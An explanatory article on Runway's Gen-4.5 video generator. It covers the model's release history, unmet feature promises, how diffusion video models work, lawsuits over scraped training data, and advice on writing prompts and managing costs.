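# Runway Gen-4.5: using the video generation model and judging the claims made for it

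## What Runway released and when

Runway Gen-4.5 is a model that generates short video clips from a written description, with or without an accompanying picture. Runway, a company in New York, announced it on 1 December 2025. The clips last 2 to 10 seconds at 720p resolution, and the company markets the model for advertisements, product shots, visual effects and film scenes.

Runway began in 2018 as a maker of AI tools for video editing, and in 2022 it helped launch the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, LMU Munich and others, according to *Gen-1*, a 2023 news report by The Decoder. When Gen-4.5 came out, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, put the team at 100 people, and the data firm PitchBook valued the company at $3.55 billion. *Runway Unveils Gen-4.5 AI Video Model* (Jungco, 2025) takes both figures from the broadcaster CNBC. Nvidia is an investor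 in Runway and makes the chips on which Runway trained and runs the model, so Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest in the model he praises on the launch page.

Four terms come up often in writing about such models. The prompts (the text a user types in) that Runway (2025) published with its sample clips illustrate all four.

*Text-to-video* means generating a clip from a written description alone. One of the launch prompts describes a polar bear inside a block of ice, strapped to a small trailer, before the camera pans right to show a goat pulling the trailer. The model has to generate the look of the bear, the goat and the light, as well as all the movement, from those words.

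*Image-to-video* means generating a clip that starts from a supplied image, with a prompt describing what happens next. Another launch prompt has a man burst out of a snowman in New York and walk away. A user with a photograph of the snowman could supply it, and the prompt would only need to describe the man bursting out and walking away.

*Prompt adherence* is how fully a clip matches its prompt. In one of Runway's examples, a person holds out a blue stone in the left hand and a red one in the right, and someone else's hand takes the blue stone. If the hand takes the red stone instead, adherence is poor, even if the clip looks good.

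*Temporal consistency* means that objects, faces and surfaces stay the same from frame to frame. Runway's prompt for a young woman with freckles, sitting quietly, is a fair test of it because the freckles have to match in all 240 frames of a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second.

### From Gen-1 to Gen-4

Gen-1, which Esser, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Gen-1*, presented in February 2023, could not make a clip from words. It needed an existing video, whose structure it kept while it changed the appearance to suit a text or a reference image, so that a filmed train door became a cartoon train door. Runway now calls Gen-1 the first publicly available video generation model. TestingCatalog's *Runway unveils Gen-4.5 video generation model that tops Video Arena* has the more careful "one of the first", and Runway's version depends in any case on counting a program that transforms footage as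 one that generates it. (The launch page for Gen-4.5 also places Gen-1 "two years ago". It was closer to three.)

Text-to-video arrived with Gen-2 a few weeks later. The safer date for it is 20 March 2023, when Runway introduced the feature in a post reproduced in PC Gamer's *This upcoming AI will make a video from just a written prompt*, although the company's product page, *Gen-2* (Germanidis, 2023), is labelled February. Gen-3 Alpha followed on 17 June 2024. *Introducing Gen-3 Alpha* (Germanidis, 2024) described it as the first of a new generation of models that Runway had trained on new infrastructure, with a major improvement over Gen-2 in fidelity, consistency and motion.

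Gen-4 came out in spring 2025 and addressed a common problem in multi-shot stories, where a character generated twice tends to look like two different people. A user supplies one reference image of a character, object or place, and the model reproduces it in new scenes and lighting. Runway claimed that Gen-4 "solves" character consistency. VentureBeat's *Runway's Gen-4 AI solves the character consistency challenge* reported that, at release, paying subscribers could make clips of five or ten seconds at 720p. Runway requires an input image for every Gen-4 clip, so the model can't work from text alone.

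### "Whisper Thunder" and the announcement

According to a later account by Marketing AI Institute, Gen-4.5 rose to the top of the leaderboards in the last week of November 2025 as an unidentified model called "David", and people in AI video tried to guess who had made it. The leaderboard Runway later cited was Video Arena, where the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks video models by the votes of people who compare two clips without knowing which model made which.

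On 1 December Runway posted that its new model was "Previously known as Whisper Thunder (aka) David". Valenzuela told CNBC that "David" refers to David and Goliath, with Google and OpenAI among the Goliaths. In one sample prompt from the launch material, the camera finds "Whisper Thunder" spelled out in alphabet magnets on a fridge. The announcement emphasized the model's first place in the ranking, with 1,247 points.

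Access came in stages, and more slowly than the first reports suggested. Valenzuela told CNBC that all customers would have the model by the end of that week, and that they would reach it through Runway's own platform, its programming interface for developers (the API) and partners' software. The dates on which these things happened are spread over several months:

- On 21 January 2026, seven weeks after the announcement, Newsshooter's *Runway Gen-4.5 Image to Video Tool* (2026) reported the arrival of image-to-video. Until then Gen-4.5 had been a text-to-video model.
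- On 10 February 2026 the model reached the API, with both text-to-video and image-to-video, according to Runway's *API Changelog & Updates*.
- By 8 April 2026 Adobe was offering it inside its Firefly video editor, as Adobe's *Generate videos using Runway video generation models* shows.

By November 2026 Gen-4.5 was available on all of Runway's paid plans, from the one called Standard upwards.

### What Runway said had improved

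Runway attributed the new model's quality to better data efficiency in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and to new techniques in post-training, the later stage that tunes the result. The company promised more dynamic action, more precise control through the prompt, and better temporal consistency. It said objects would move with realistic weight and momentum, liquids would flow properly, and fine details such as strands of hair or the weave of a cloth would hold together in motion. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that Gen-4.5 follows instructions better than Gen-4 and looks more consistent.

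Both may well be true, but Runway did not publish measurements comparing Gen-4.5 with Gen-4 on either. For Gen-1, it had reported a user study in which 73.53% preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 88.24% to those of Text2Live, another editing method. For Gen-4.5, it offered sample clips it chose itself and the Video Arena score, which it used to place the model above its competitors. The wording doesn't help much in judging the size of the step, since Runway had already claimed gains in fidelity, consistency and motion for Gen-3 Alpha, and realistic motion, superior prompt adherence and a milestone in simulating physics for Gen-4. On the same page, the company acknowledged remaining errors, including objects that vanish after being hidden from view.

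Runway also told customers that Gen-4.5 would keep the speed and efficiency of Gen-4 and cost about the same. The two models cost exactly the same, at 12 credits (Runway's unit of payment) per second of video. Runway gave no generation times with its speed claim.

A more tangible difference, which got less attention in the announcement, is that Gen-4.5 can generate video from a text prompt alone, whereas Gen-4 needed an image to start from.

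### Which promised features arrived

At launch, Runway said it would bring "all existing control modes" to Gen-4.5, including image-to-video, keyframes and video-to-video. Keyframes are images that set how the clip must look at chosen moments, typically the first and the last, while the model fills in the movement between them. Video-to-video alters existing footage, as Gen-1 did. TestingCatalog prematurely reported that these modes were already available in Gen-4.5.

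Ten days later, on 11 December, Runway promised three more features in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025): native audio (dialogue, sound effects and background noise that the model generates along with the picture), editing of the sound in existing videos, and multi-shot editing, which applies one change consistently across all the shots of a longer video.

| Feature | Announced | Position in autumn 2026 |
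|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 1 December 2025 | In Gen-4.5 since January 2026 |
| Keyframes | 1 December 2025 | Not an input of Gen-4.5; Runway directs users to its Animate Frames app |
| Video-to-video | 1 December 2025 | Not an input of Gen-4.5; Runway directs users to a separate model, Aleph 2.0 |
| Native audio | 11 December 2025 | Absent from Gen-4.5's published specification |
| Audio editing | 11 December 2025 | Absent from the specification |
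| Multi-shot editing | 11 December 2025 | Absent from the specification |

The main evidence for the right-hand column is Runway's help page for Gen-4.5. In October 2026, most of a year after the launch, it listed text and images as the only inputs, with support for others "coming soon". Runway offers keyframes and video-to-video, but not in Gen-4.5. Aleph 2.0, which reached the API on 2 June 2026, edits clips of 2 to 30 seconds according to a text prompt and accepts up to five keyframe images.

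Readers are most likely to be misled about sound, because Runway described it as both available and forthcoming. Its announcement of 11 December 2025 has Gen-4.5 "now" supporting native audio, but a line at the foot of the same page lists the new capabilities as "coming soon" to the web product. The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades* reported audio as already available, so anyone who read only the news would think that Gen-4.5 clips have had sound since 2025. The "coming soon" line was still there in August 2026. The API notice of February 2026 covers clip lengths and the two input types but doesn't mention audio. Runway may have had a working version in December 2025, when it published sample instructions for multi-shot edits, or some business customers may have one under a private arrangement. For an ordinary subscriber, the sensible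 assumption is that a Gen-4.5 clip is silent and that the sound has to come from another tool.

On 20 August 2026 Runway began rolling out a substantial addition that was not among these promises. API customers, enabled account by account, can get Gen-4.5 clips in high dynamic range, which preserves more detail in bright and dark areas than ordinary video, and in file formats that effects studios use for compositing.

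### Gen-4.5 among the models Runway sells

In November 2026, Gen-4.5 was still the newest model in Runway's numbered series, and Runway still described it on the launch page as the world's top-rated video model. When the company withdrew Gen-3 Alpha Turbo from its API on 30 July 2026, it recommended Gen-4.5 to developers who wanted the best quality and Gen-4 Turbo, a cheaper variant of Gen-4, to those who wanted speed.

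However, Runway's own series is now a small part of what it sells. The company began offering other firms' models to developers in September 2025, starting with Google's Veo 3, and added several a month during 2026. Many of these models do things that Gen-4.5 does not. The table compares Gen-4.5 with four models that Runway offers through the API.

| Model | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Sound |
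|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | 10 seconds | 720p | None listed |
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | 4K | Yes |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | 1080p | Yes |
| WAN 3.0 | 30 seconds | 1080p | Yes |
| Kling 3.0 4K | 15 seconds | 4K | Yes |

Kling 3.0 accepts prompts that describe up to six separate shots, and three of these models (Seedance 2.0, WAN 3.0 and Kling 3.0) accept keyframes. A customer who needs speech, a longer take or native 4K video therefore has a reason to choose another model on Runway, though these features don't show which model makes the better-looking ten-second clip. Runway encourages this choice. In August 2026, a banner above its own page about Gen-4 advertised unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, to buyers of its Max plan. Between mid-September and 20 November 2026, Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* listed new versions of Seedance and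 Google's Gemini Omni, along with many image and audio models, but no changes to Gen-4.5.

The company's research has meanwhile moved towards world models, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Runway built its first world model, GWM-1, on Gen-4.5. It generates video frame by frame in real time while a user steers the camera or a robot's commands drive the scene. Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, presents a robotics platform that runs on GWM-1 alongside the creative software and the API. A successor, GWM Worlds 2, which Runway released as a research preview on 3 September 2026, generates 720p video together with sound that responds to the user's actions. Runway therefore has its own model that produces picture and sound together, but it is a simulator for users to explore, separate from the clip generator that subscribers find under the name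 Gen-4.5.

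## How such a model makes a video, and what is known of Gen-4.5's construction

Runway has published no technical paper on Gen-4.5, but it refers to the work behind the model as "video diffusion model optimization", which places Gen-4.5 in a well-documented family. One of the fullest accounts of such a system is *Wan* (2025), which explains how the Chinese company Alibaba's video model Wan works. Alibaba also released the model's code and weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The example below uses Wan and its figures, and Gen-4.5's figures may differ.

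### From prompt to clip

A diffusion model makes an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Doing this directly on the pixels would take a great deal of computation, so most current video models work on a compressed numerical form of the video, called the latent.

**Compression.** A separate network, the autoencoder, has an encoder that turns a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a video. Developers train the two together until the decoded video closely matches the original. In Wan, one latent frame stands for four video frames, and each position in it stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each position holds 16 numbers, or channels, in a code that the autoencoder developed in training, rather than red, green and blue values. The encoder is used mainly during training, to turn real videos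 into latents. When a user types a prompt, there is no video to compress, so the model has to produce the latent from scratch.

**Encoding the prompt.** A text encoder, a language network trained separately beforehand, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Wan's encoder handles English and Chinese, and its list has room for 512 vectors. The main network uses the vectors through cross-attention. At each layer, it compares every part of the latent with every vector and mixes in information from those that match best. The vectors for "red balloon" can therefore affect the region where a balloon is forming more than they affect the sky behind it.

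Prompt adherence also depends on the text that accompanied the training videos. A model can hardly learn to follow "the camera pans right" if the captions never mention the camera. Descriptions taken from web pages are often too short, so Wan's developers trained a second model to write detailed captions, with extra training examples for counting, camera angle, camera movement, and spatial relations such as left and right.

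**Noise and denoising.** Generation begins with a full-size latent of random numbers. Cloudflare's *Gen-4.5* documentation lists a seed among the inputs, which fixes those numbers so that a user can start from the same noise again. The main network takes in the noisy latent, the prompt vectors and a number indicating how far the process has got. It outputs the direction in which each number in the latent should move. The program moves each number a little in that direction and runs the network again, typically a few dozen times. Wan generates all the frames together. At each step, its network relates every part of the clip to every other part, so the first second can still change to fit the last.

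The network learns these directions from real videos, where the right answer is available. Wan's developers used a method called flow matching, and its training objective is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1,\,c,\,t}\;\lVert\, u(x_t, c, t;\theta) - (x_1 - x_0)\,\rVert^2, \qquad x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

- $x_1$ is the latent of a real training video, and $x_0$ is a grid of random noise of the same size.
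- $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It sets the mixture: at 0 there is only noise, at 1 only video.
- $x_t$ is the resulting mixture, which the network receives as input.
- $c$ is the video's caption in encoded form.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $u(x_t, c, t;\theta)$ is the direction it predicts.
- $x_1 - x_0$ is the correct direction, a straight line from the noise to the video.
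- The double bars with the square measure the error over all the numbers in the latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over many videos, noises and mixtures. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average, $\mathcal{L}$, as small as possible.

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the real video, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct direction for the network to predict is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 by the remaining three quarters of 1.2 gives 0.8, the value in the real video. Many older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the direction. The two are closely related, because one can calculate the video, and therefore the direction, from the mixture and the noise.

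The network goes from noise to video in many small steps because a single jump would produce a blur. Almost any video is compatible with pure noise, so under this objective the best prediction at the start is an average over all the videos that might fit the prompt, and an average of many videos is blurry. A small step towards that average narrows the possibilities, which makes the next prediction sharper. Broad layout therefore tends to settle early and fine detail late. Saichandran and colleagues used this order in a 2025 paper on image generation that appears in Runway's *Research Papers*. They started the process with a description of the overall scene and added finer details as it went on. Compared with Stable Diffusion, this improved the match between image and prompt on 85% of the prompts in a standard test set, by up to 4% on average.

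**Guidance.** A network trained in this way often follows the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers leave out the caption for a share of the videos, so that the same network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

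$$\hat{u} = u_{\text{without}} + w\,(u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}})$$

Here $u_{\text{with}}$ and $u_{\text{without}}$ are the predictions with and without the prompt, $w$ is the strength of the guidance and $\hat{u}$ is the direction used. If the network predicts 0.7 for some number with the prompt and 0.5 without it, a strength of 5 gives 1.5. Strong guidance makes the video follow the prompt more closely, but it tends to make the results less varied and can give them harsh colours and contrast. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, because the network runs twice per step. Runway hasn't said whether Gen-4.5 uses it.

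In image-to-video generation, a common design uses the encoder to compress the supplied image into a latent for the first frame. The network receives this latent at every denoising step, alongside the noisy latent and a marker showing which frame is given and which frames it has to generate. The rest of the clip still starts as noise. Some models also pass a summary of the image through cross-attention, as they do with the prompt. Wan's autoencoder suits this design because it compresses the first frame in space but not in time, so it can treat a single image as a one-frame video.

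Starting from an image doesn't guarantee temporal consistency, because the network still has to generate every later frame, including things the image doesn't show, such as the back of a person's head.

**Decoding.** After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into frames. Wan's decoder decodes the clip in chunks of at most four frames and carries some information from each chunk to the next so that no join is visible. The decoder has to fill in detail that the latent has no room for, such as small lettering or single hairs, from what it learned in training. Text on a shop sign can therefore be smeared even when the scene is well planned.

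### How large a ten-second clip is

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. At a resolution of 1280 by 720, each frame has 921,600 pixels, so the clip has about 221 million. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, which makes about 664 million colour values.

With Wan's compression, the 240 frames become 60 latent frames, each 90 positions high and 160 wide, with 16 channels:

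60 × 90 × 160 × 16 = 13,824,000

That is 48 times fewer numbers than in the pixels. (Wan handles the first frame separately, which would add one more latent frame and bring the total to about 14 million.)

Runway has not published Gen-4.5's compression rate, and the rates of other models vary widely. Based on the figures *Wan* gives for its competitors, the same clip would be 6.9 million numbers in Mochi and Step Video, and 3.5 million in Open Sora Plan, which keeps 4 channels where Wan keeps 16. Stronger compression reduces the computation needed for generation but leaves more detail for the decoder to fill in.

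The amount of computation depends more on how many pieces the main network has to relate to one another. Wan's network groups the latent positions into patches of 2 by 2, which makes 60 × 45 × 80 = 216,000 patches for the ten-second clip. With full attention, it compares each patch with every other in every layer at every denoising step. Doubling the length of a clip therefore doubles the patches and quadruples the comparisons.

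| Clip, at 24 frames a second | Patches | Comparisons per attention pass | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 720p | 108,000 | 12 billion | 1 |
| 10 seconds, 720p | 216,000 | 47 billion | 4 |
| 10 seconds, 1080p | about 486,000 | 236 billion | 20 |
| 10 seconds, 4K | 1,944,000 | 3,800 billion | 324 |

Total computation doesn't rise quite as steeply as the last column of the table, because the computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the number of patches. But the table still shows why short clips at 720p take so much less computation than long ones at high resolution. Training has the same problem. Wan's developers found that clips of 81 frames at 1280 by 720, under three and a half seconds at Gen-4.5's frame rate, slowed training badly and used so much memory that it became unstable. So they began with small still images and raised the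 resolution and length in stages.

Gen-4.5's limits of ten seconds and 720p are better understood as a choice about how much computing to use on each clip than as hard limits. Other models on Runway's service produce 30-second clips or 4K video. A developer can go beyond such limits by compressing the video more, restricting attention to nearby patches, or generating a small video and enlarging it with a second network. Runway charges the same price per second for short and long clips, so its pricing doesn't show how quickly its own costs rise with clip length.

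### What Runway has disclosed about Gen-4.5

Besides using the word "diffusion", Runway has disclosed a little about its hardware. It used Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) at every stage of development and runs the finished model on Hopper and Blackwell, two successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. It has not said how many chips it used or for how long.

Runway claims better data efficiency in pre-training, which would normally mean getting a better model from the same amount of data, or an equally good one from less. One established way to do this is to select the training data more carefully. Wan's developers used automatic filters to discard about half of their initial collection for faults such as blur, overexposure, heavy on-screen text and a length of four seconds or less. They then sorted the remaining clips by movement, reducing the share of interviews and aerial shots,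 in which little moves except the camera, and excluding shaky footage and crowded streets. Better captions also help. Runway may have used any of these methods or something quite different, and it has given no figures that would let outsiders judge the gain.

Runway has not published the number of parameters in Gen-4.5, its architecture, the amount or sources of its training video, or the computing power used to train it. Runway's list of research papers has no entry between September 2025 and July 2026, the period in which Gen-4.5 came out. By contrast, Alibaba has said that the larger version of Wan has 14 billion parameters and was trained on billions of images and videos. Runway was more open in 2023, when it published a research paper on Gen-1.

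Runway says Gen-4.5 is as fast as Gen-4 and costs the same, but this is weak evidence of the model's size. A company can charge the same price for a larger model, and faster chips or fewer denoising steps can offset the extra computation.

Third-party sites give some details that don't come from Runway's launch page. ImagineArt, which resells access to the model, says in its documentation, *Runway 4.5*, that the model has a "Transformer-based architecture". That is quite likely true, since transformers (networks built around attention), such as Wan, have become the standard choice for video diffusion. But ImagineArt gives no source, and anyone would guess the same of a video model released in late 2025.

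### What post-training usually involves

Pre-training on a huge collection of videos of uneven quality teaches a video model what the world looks like, but also teaches it bad camera work. Post-training then shifts its output towards clips that people want.

The simplest method is further training on a carefully chosen set that is small compared with the pre-training data, which for Wan ran to billions of items. Wan's developers took the top 20% of their images, as ranked by a model trained to judge quality, and added others that staff picked by hand, partly to fill in concepts the collection lacked. They also selected millions of video clips with simple movement and millions with complex movement, balanced across 12 categories such as animals, people and vehicles.

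Another approach is to score what the model generates and adjust its weights to raise the score. The scores may come from people who choose between two clips, from a network trained to imitate such choices, or from a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. Grace Luo and Jonathan Granskog, who both appear as authors on Runway's list of papers, tried the last of these with colleagues in *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025). They had a vision-language model rate an image generator's pictures and used the ratings to update the generator directly. This added new controls for properties such as colour palette, line weight and horizon position. The work was on still images, and Runway hasn't said that it used the method for Gen-4.5.

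Post-training can also make a model faster. In distillation, developers train a network to reach in a few steps the result that the original reaches in many. Runway's researchers combined distillation with training on the model's own outputs in Solaris, a September 2026 system that generates a computer interface frame by frame as the user moves the mouse. Solaris builds each new frame on its earlier ones, so small errors would accumulate without training on its own outputs.

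The right reading of Runway's claims for Gen-4.5 depends on which of these methods the company used. Tuning on clips with good movement could plausibly produce the realistic weight and momentum that Runway advertises. Tuning on viewers' choices would raise the model's score in any contest that viewers decide, even if objects in its clips obeyed the laws of physics no better than before.

### The "Autoregressive-to-Diffusion" claim

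Runway's "Autoregressive-to-Diffusion" (A2D) project concerns a different kind of model from Gen-4.5, though many websites report that Gen-4.5 uses an architecture of that name.

*Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Vision Language Models* (Arriola, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes in images and produces text. Such models are usually autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. This is slow, so the researchers retrained an existing autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, to fill in blocks of eight tokens in parallel. The "noise" here is a set of blanked-out tokens, and "denoising" means predicting them. A confidence threshold controls how many tokens the model fills in at once, so a user can trade accuracy for speed.

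The researchers retrained the model gradually, starting with small blocks and increasing them to eight tokens, because an abrupt change would have erased much of what the original model could do. The retraining needed only 400,000 training pairs, compared with at least 12 million for an earlier diffusion model of the same kind. The resulting model cannot produce video frames, and the researchers tested it on describing images and answering questions about them.

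Runway published A2D on 24 September 2025, about ten weeks before it announced Gen-4.5. Arriola and colleagues don't mention a video generator in development, and Runway doesn't mention A2D on the Gen-4.5 launch page and lists it as separate research. Other people's websites probably conflate the two because both are described with the word "diffusion" and came out close together.

Runway may have used A2D to caption Gen-4.5's training data, though this is speculation. Video models need detailed captions, and a fast model that describes images would be useful for writing them. Alibaba built Wan's caption model on a Qwen language model too. Even then, A2D would be a tool for preparing data, not the architecture of Gen-4.5. When Runway converted Gen-4.5 into the world model GWM-1, it made the opposite change to A2D's, since GWM-1 generates one frame after another.

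### Training data and the disputes over it

Runway has not said which videos it used to train Gen-4.5. What the public knows about its training data mostly concerns an earlier model.

In July 2024, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* described a leaked document that showed a company-wide effort to collect popular YouTube creators' videos and pirated films for training Gen-3. According to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos*, the channels recommended in the document's spreadsheets included those of Pixar, Disney and the Monterey Bay Aquarium. A sheet headed "Non-YouTube Source" had 14 links, including an unauthorized archive of Studio Ghibli films and sites for pirated anime. When 404 Media's reporters typed the names of YouTubers from the list into Runway's generator, it returned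 clips that strongly resembled those YouTubers' videos.

The spreadsheets are good evidence of what Runway's staff set out to collect, but weaker evidence of what went into the finished model, because developers discard much of what they gather. The resemblances add some evidence that the material was used in training, though a model can also learn a popular YouTuber's style from copies and imitations elsewhere on the web.

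The reports led to lawsuits in 2026. David Gardner, a YouTube creator in Los Angeles County, sued on 23 February on behalf of a proposed class that he expects to exceed one million people. In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), his lawyers allege that Runway used automated tools to download videos and software to avoid detection. They attribute this to a former employee, citing 404 Media's article. They also cite The Atlantic's estimate of 15 million scraped videos, but that figure covers several companies and is not a count of Runway's training set. Reuters reported that Runway did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Brittain, *YouTuber propone demanda colectiva contra Runway AI sobre derechos de autor*). Another creator filed a similar suit four days after Gardner, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026).

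These cases differ from most disputes over AI training, which center on whether copying a work to train a model is fair use. Gardner's main claim rests on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing a technical barrier that protects a copyrighted work. He argues that YouTube lets the public stream videos but withholds the files, and that Runway bypassed the barrier to get them. On this theory, Runway broke the law by the way it obtained the videos, so a good argument that training is fair use might not protect the company. Gardner also treats each download as a separate violation. The law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation, so with a million creators in the class, even one video each at the lowest rate would come to $200 million.

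In a similar case, Apple argued that anyone can watch a YouTube video, so scraping one bypasses no access restriction. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in an early ruling, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. He held that YouTube's measures do restrict access, because they limit viewers to its own platform and streaming technology. Judges have also let similar suits against ByteDance and Snap proceed. In early November 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway over scraped YouTube videos, as *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* (Lidgett, 2026) reports.

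At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't establish that Runway did what the plaintiffs describe. It does bring the case closer to the point where each side must hand over documents, which could provide the first firm evidence of what Runway trained on.

It is not known whether any of this concerns Gen-4.5, and nobody has yet produced evidence that ties particular videos to it. Gardner sued twelve weeks after Runway announced Gen-4.5, but Gen-3 is the only model he names in his factual allegations. AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc* summarises the plaintiffs' claims in another case as covering "Gen-3 and other generative video models". It would be normal for a company to reuse a video collection from one generation of models to the next, and Runway has not said that it started a new one for Gen-4.5.

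Two other lawsuits against Runway are about images and shouldn't be counted as evidence about Gen-4.5. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some claims by a group of artists against Runway and other companies, and allowed others to continue. The car photography company EVOX sued in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures that it believes were in the training data of Stable Diffusion, the image generator Runway helped launch. Runway asked the court on 12 October to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it did not train that model, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

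Runway's customers are a further source of data. The terms reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Runway Terms of Service* give Runway a perpetual, irrevocable licence to train and improve its models on whatever people put into the service or generate with it. That would include a client's unreleased product photograph uploaded as the first frame of a clip, unless the customer's contract with Runway provides otherwise. The generated clips may be less useful than the uploads as raw training material. Wan's developers found that even a share of AI-generated images under 10% could noticeably harm a model, and they filtered such images out. A record of which clips customers kept or rejected would still be valuable in post-training.

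European law may eventually lead Runway to disclose more about Gen-4.5's training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content using an official template, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. If Gen-4.5 counts as such a model, Runway must publish a summary for it. Neither the launch page nor the company's list of research papers includes one.

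## Making a clip: inputs, settings, prompts and cost

Runway charges for every attempt, including discarded ones, so the aim at each stage is to get a usable clip in few attempts. For example, a 30-second bakery advertisement could consist of six five-second shots.

### Text or image

With text alone, the model generates a new baker, oven and lighting for each shot, so six shots would probably show six different bakers. A supplied image becomes the first frame and sets how all three look. Runway recommends text for footage that doesn't need an exact character or place, such as background shots and stock effects. It also says text works better for complex movement because no starting image constrains it. For the bakery, steam rising from a tray of rolls could come from text, but the shots of the baker should start from images.

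Images also make it cheaper to settle how a shot looks. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists a 720p still from Runway's image model at 5 credits and a five-second Gen-4.5 clip at 60, so twelve tries at the baker's face and apron cost as much as one clip.

The input image needs checking before upload. Runway's *Prompting Guide* warns that blurry hands or faces may get worse in motion. An image can also contain signs of movement that override the prompt. In Runway's example, the prompt described a parked, motionless car, but the photograph had motion blur and clouds of dust, and the car in the clip moved. After the blur and dust were removed, the same prompt worked.

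### Shape, length and frame rate

Runway gives these specifications for Gen-4.5 on its website:

| Setting | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 to 10 seconds | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p | 720p |
| Shape, with size in pixels | 16:9 (1280 × 720) | 16:9 (1280 × 720), 9:16 (720 × 1280), 1:1 (960 × 960), 4:3 (1104 × 832), 3:4 (832 × 1104), 21:9 (1584 × 672) |
| Frames per second | 24 or 25 | 24 or 25 |
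| Price | 12 credits a second | 12 credits a second |
| Surcharge for ProRes or PNG sequence | 5 credits a second | 5 credits a second |

On Runway's site, you can only make a vertical clip by starting from an image. This is probably a limit of the website and not of the model, because Cloudflare's *RunwayML Gen-4.5* includes an example of a vertical clip made from text alone. Vertical and square clips have exactly as many pixels as widescreen ones, so they don't lose detail overall. By default the clip takes the shape of the image, and choosing a different shape crops the image.

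**Length.** A longer clip has time for several actions in sequence. If the clip is too short for what the prompt describes, the movement looks rushed or the model inserts a cut. But a mistake in the eighth second of a ten-second clip wastes 120 credits, so five seconds or less is better for a shot with one action.

The **frame rate** should match the footage that will surround the clip. Cinema normally uses 24 frames a second and European television uses 25. The price is the same for both.

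### Writing the prompt

A first attempt at the main bakery shot might be:

> A beautiful cinematic shot of a baker, dynamic camera, 4K.

*AI camera prompts* (Retta, 2026), a guide on Runway's site written for Gen-4.5, criticizes a very similar prompt about a woman in a market. The prompt doesn't specify the framing, the angle, or the camera's movement, direction, speed or relation to the person, so all six will vary each time the model runs. "Beautiful" describes nothing visible, and "4K" can't affect a model whose output is 720p.

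A second version names things that a camera could record:

> Medium shot at eye level of a baker in a white apron. She takes a round loaf out of a brick oven.

This is already worth generating once, to see what the model makes of the baker and the oven. The third version adds the camera movement, the order of events and the light:

> The camera starts in a medium shot at eye level and pushes in steadily as a baker in a white apron lifts a round loaf out of a brick oven, then sets it on a table. The shot ends close on the steaming loaf. Orange light from the oven falls on her from the left, and the rest of the room is dim.

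"Pushes in" is an established film term for a camera that moves towards its subject. "Steadily" sets the speed. Retta warns that when a prompt doesn't set one, the camera tends to move erratically and too fast. "As" links the camera's movement to the baker's, and "then" puts her two actions in order. The sentence about the loaf gives the camera's movement an end point. For any complicated movement, Retta likewise recommends describing what comes into view at each stage, because a string of commands such as "orbit and crane up and push in" tends to make the camera drift aimlessly.

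For tighter control over timing, Runway suggests adding timestamps below the description:

> [00:00 through 00:03] she lifts the loaf out of the oven
> [00:03 through 00:05] she sets it on the table

The model follows the times given in a prompt only roughly, and they have to be plausible. Half a second isn't enough for someone to cross a room, but three seconds might be.

If the shot starts from an image, most of the prompt becomes unnecessary:

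> The camera pushes in steadily as the woman lifts the loaf out of the oven, then sets it down on the table.

The picture already shows the apron, the bricks and the orange light. Runway recommends describing appearance in an image-to-video prompt only when something changes or is missing from the picture, such as a customer who walks in halfway through the clip.

Runway also advises describing what should appear ("sharp focus") rather than what shouldn't ("not blurry"), because the model still has to interpret the unwanted idea and may include it. It sees no point in writing prompts as JSON, a structured data format that some users believe gives more accurate results. Runway calls this a placebo effect because the format leads people to add details they would otherwise have left out, and those details improve the results.

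Retta gives a fixed order for the parts of a prompt, starting with shot size and angle, but Runway's help page on text prompts says that order makes no difference. Retta also removes "cinematic" from the market prompt as useless, yet the word appears in several of the ready-made prompts in the same guide. Runway illustrates its advice with sample clips but has published no controlled comparison of different wordings, so all of this is best treated as the advice of experienced users.

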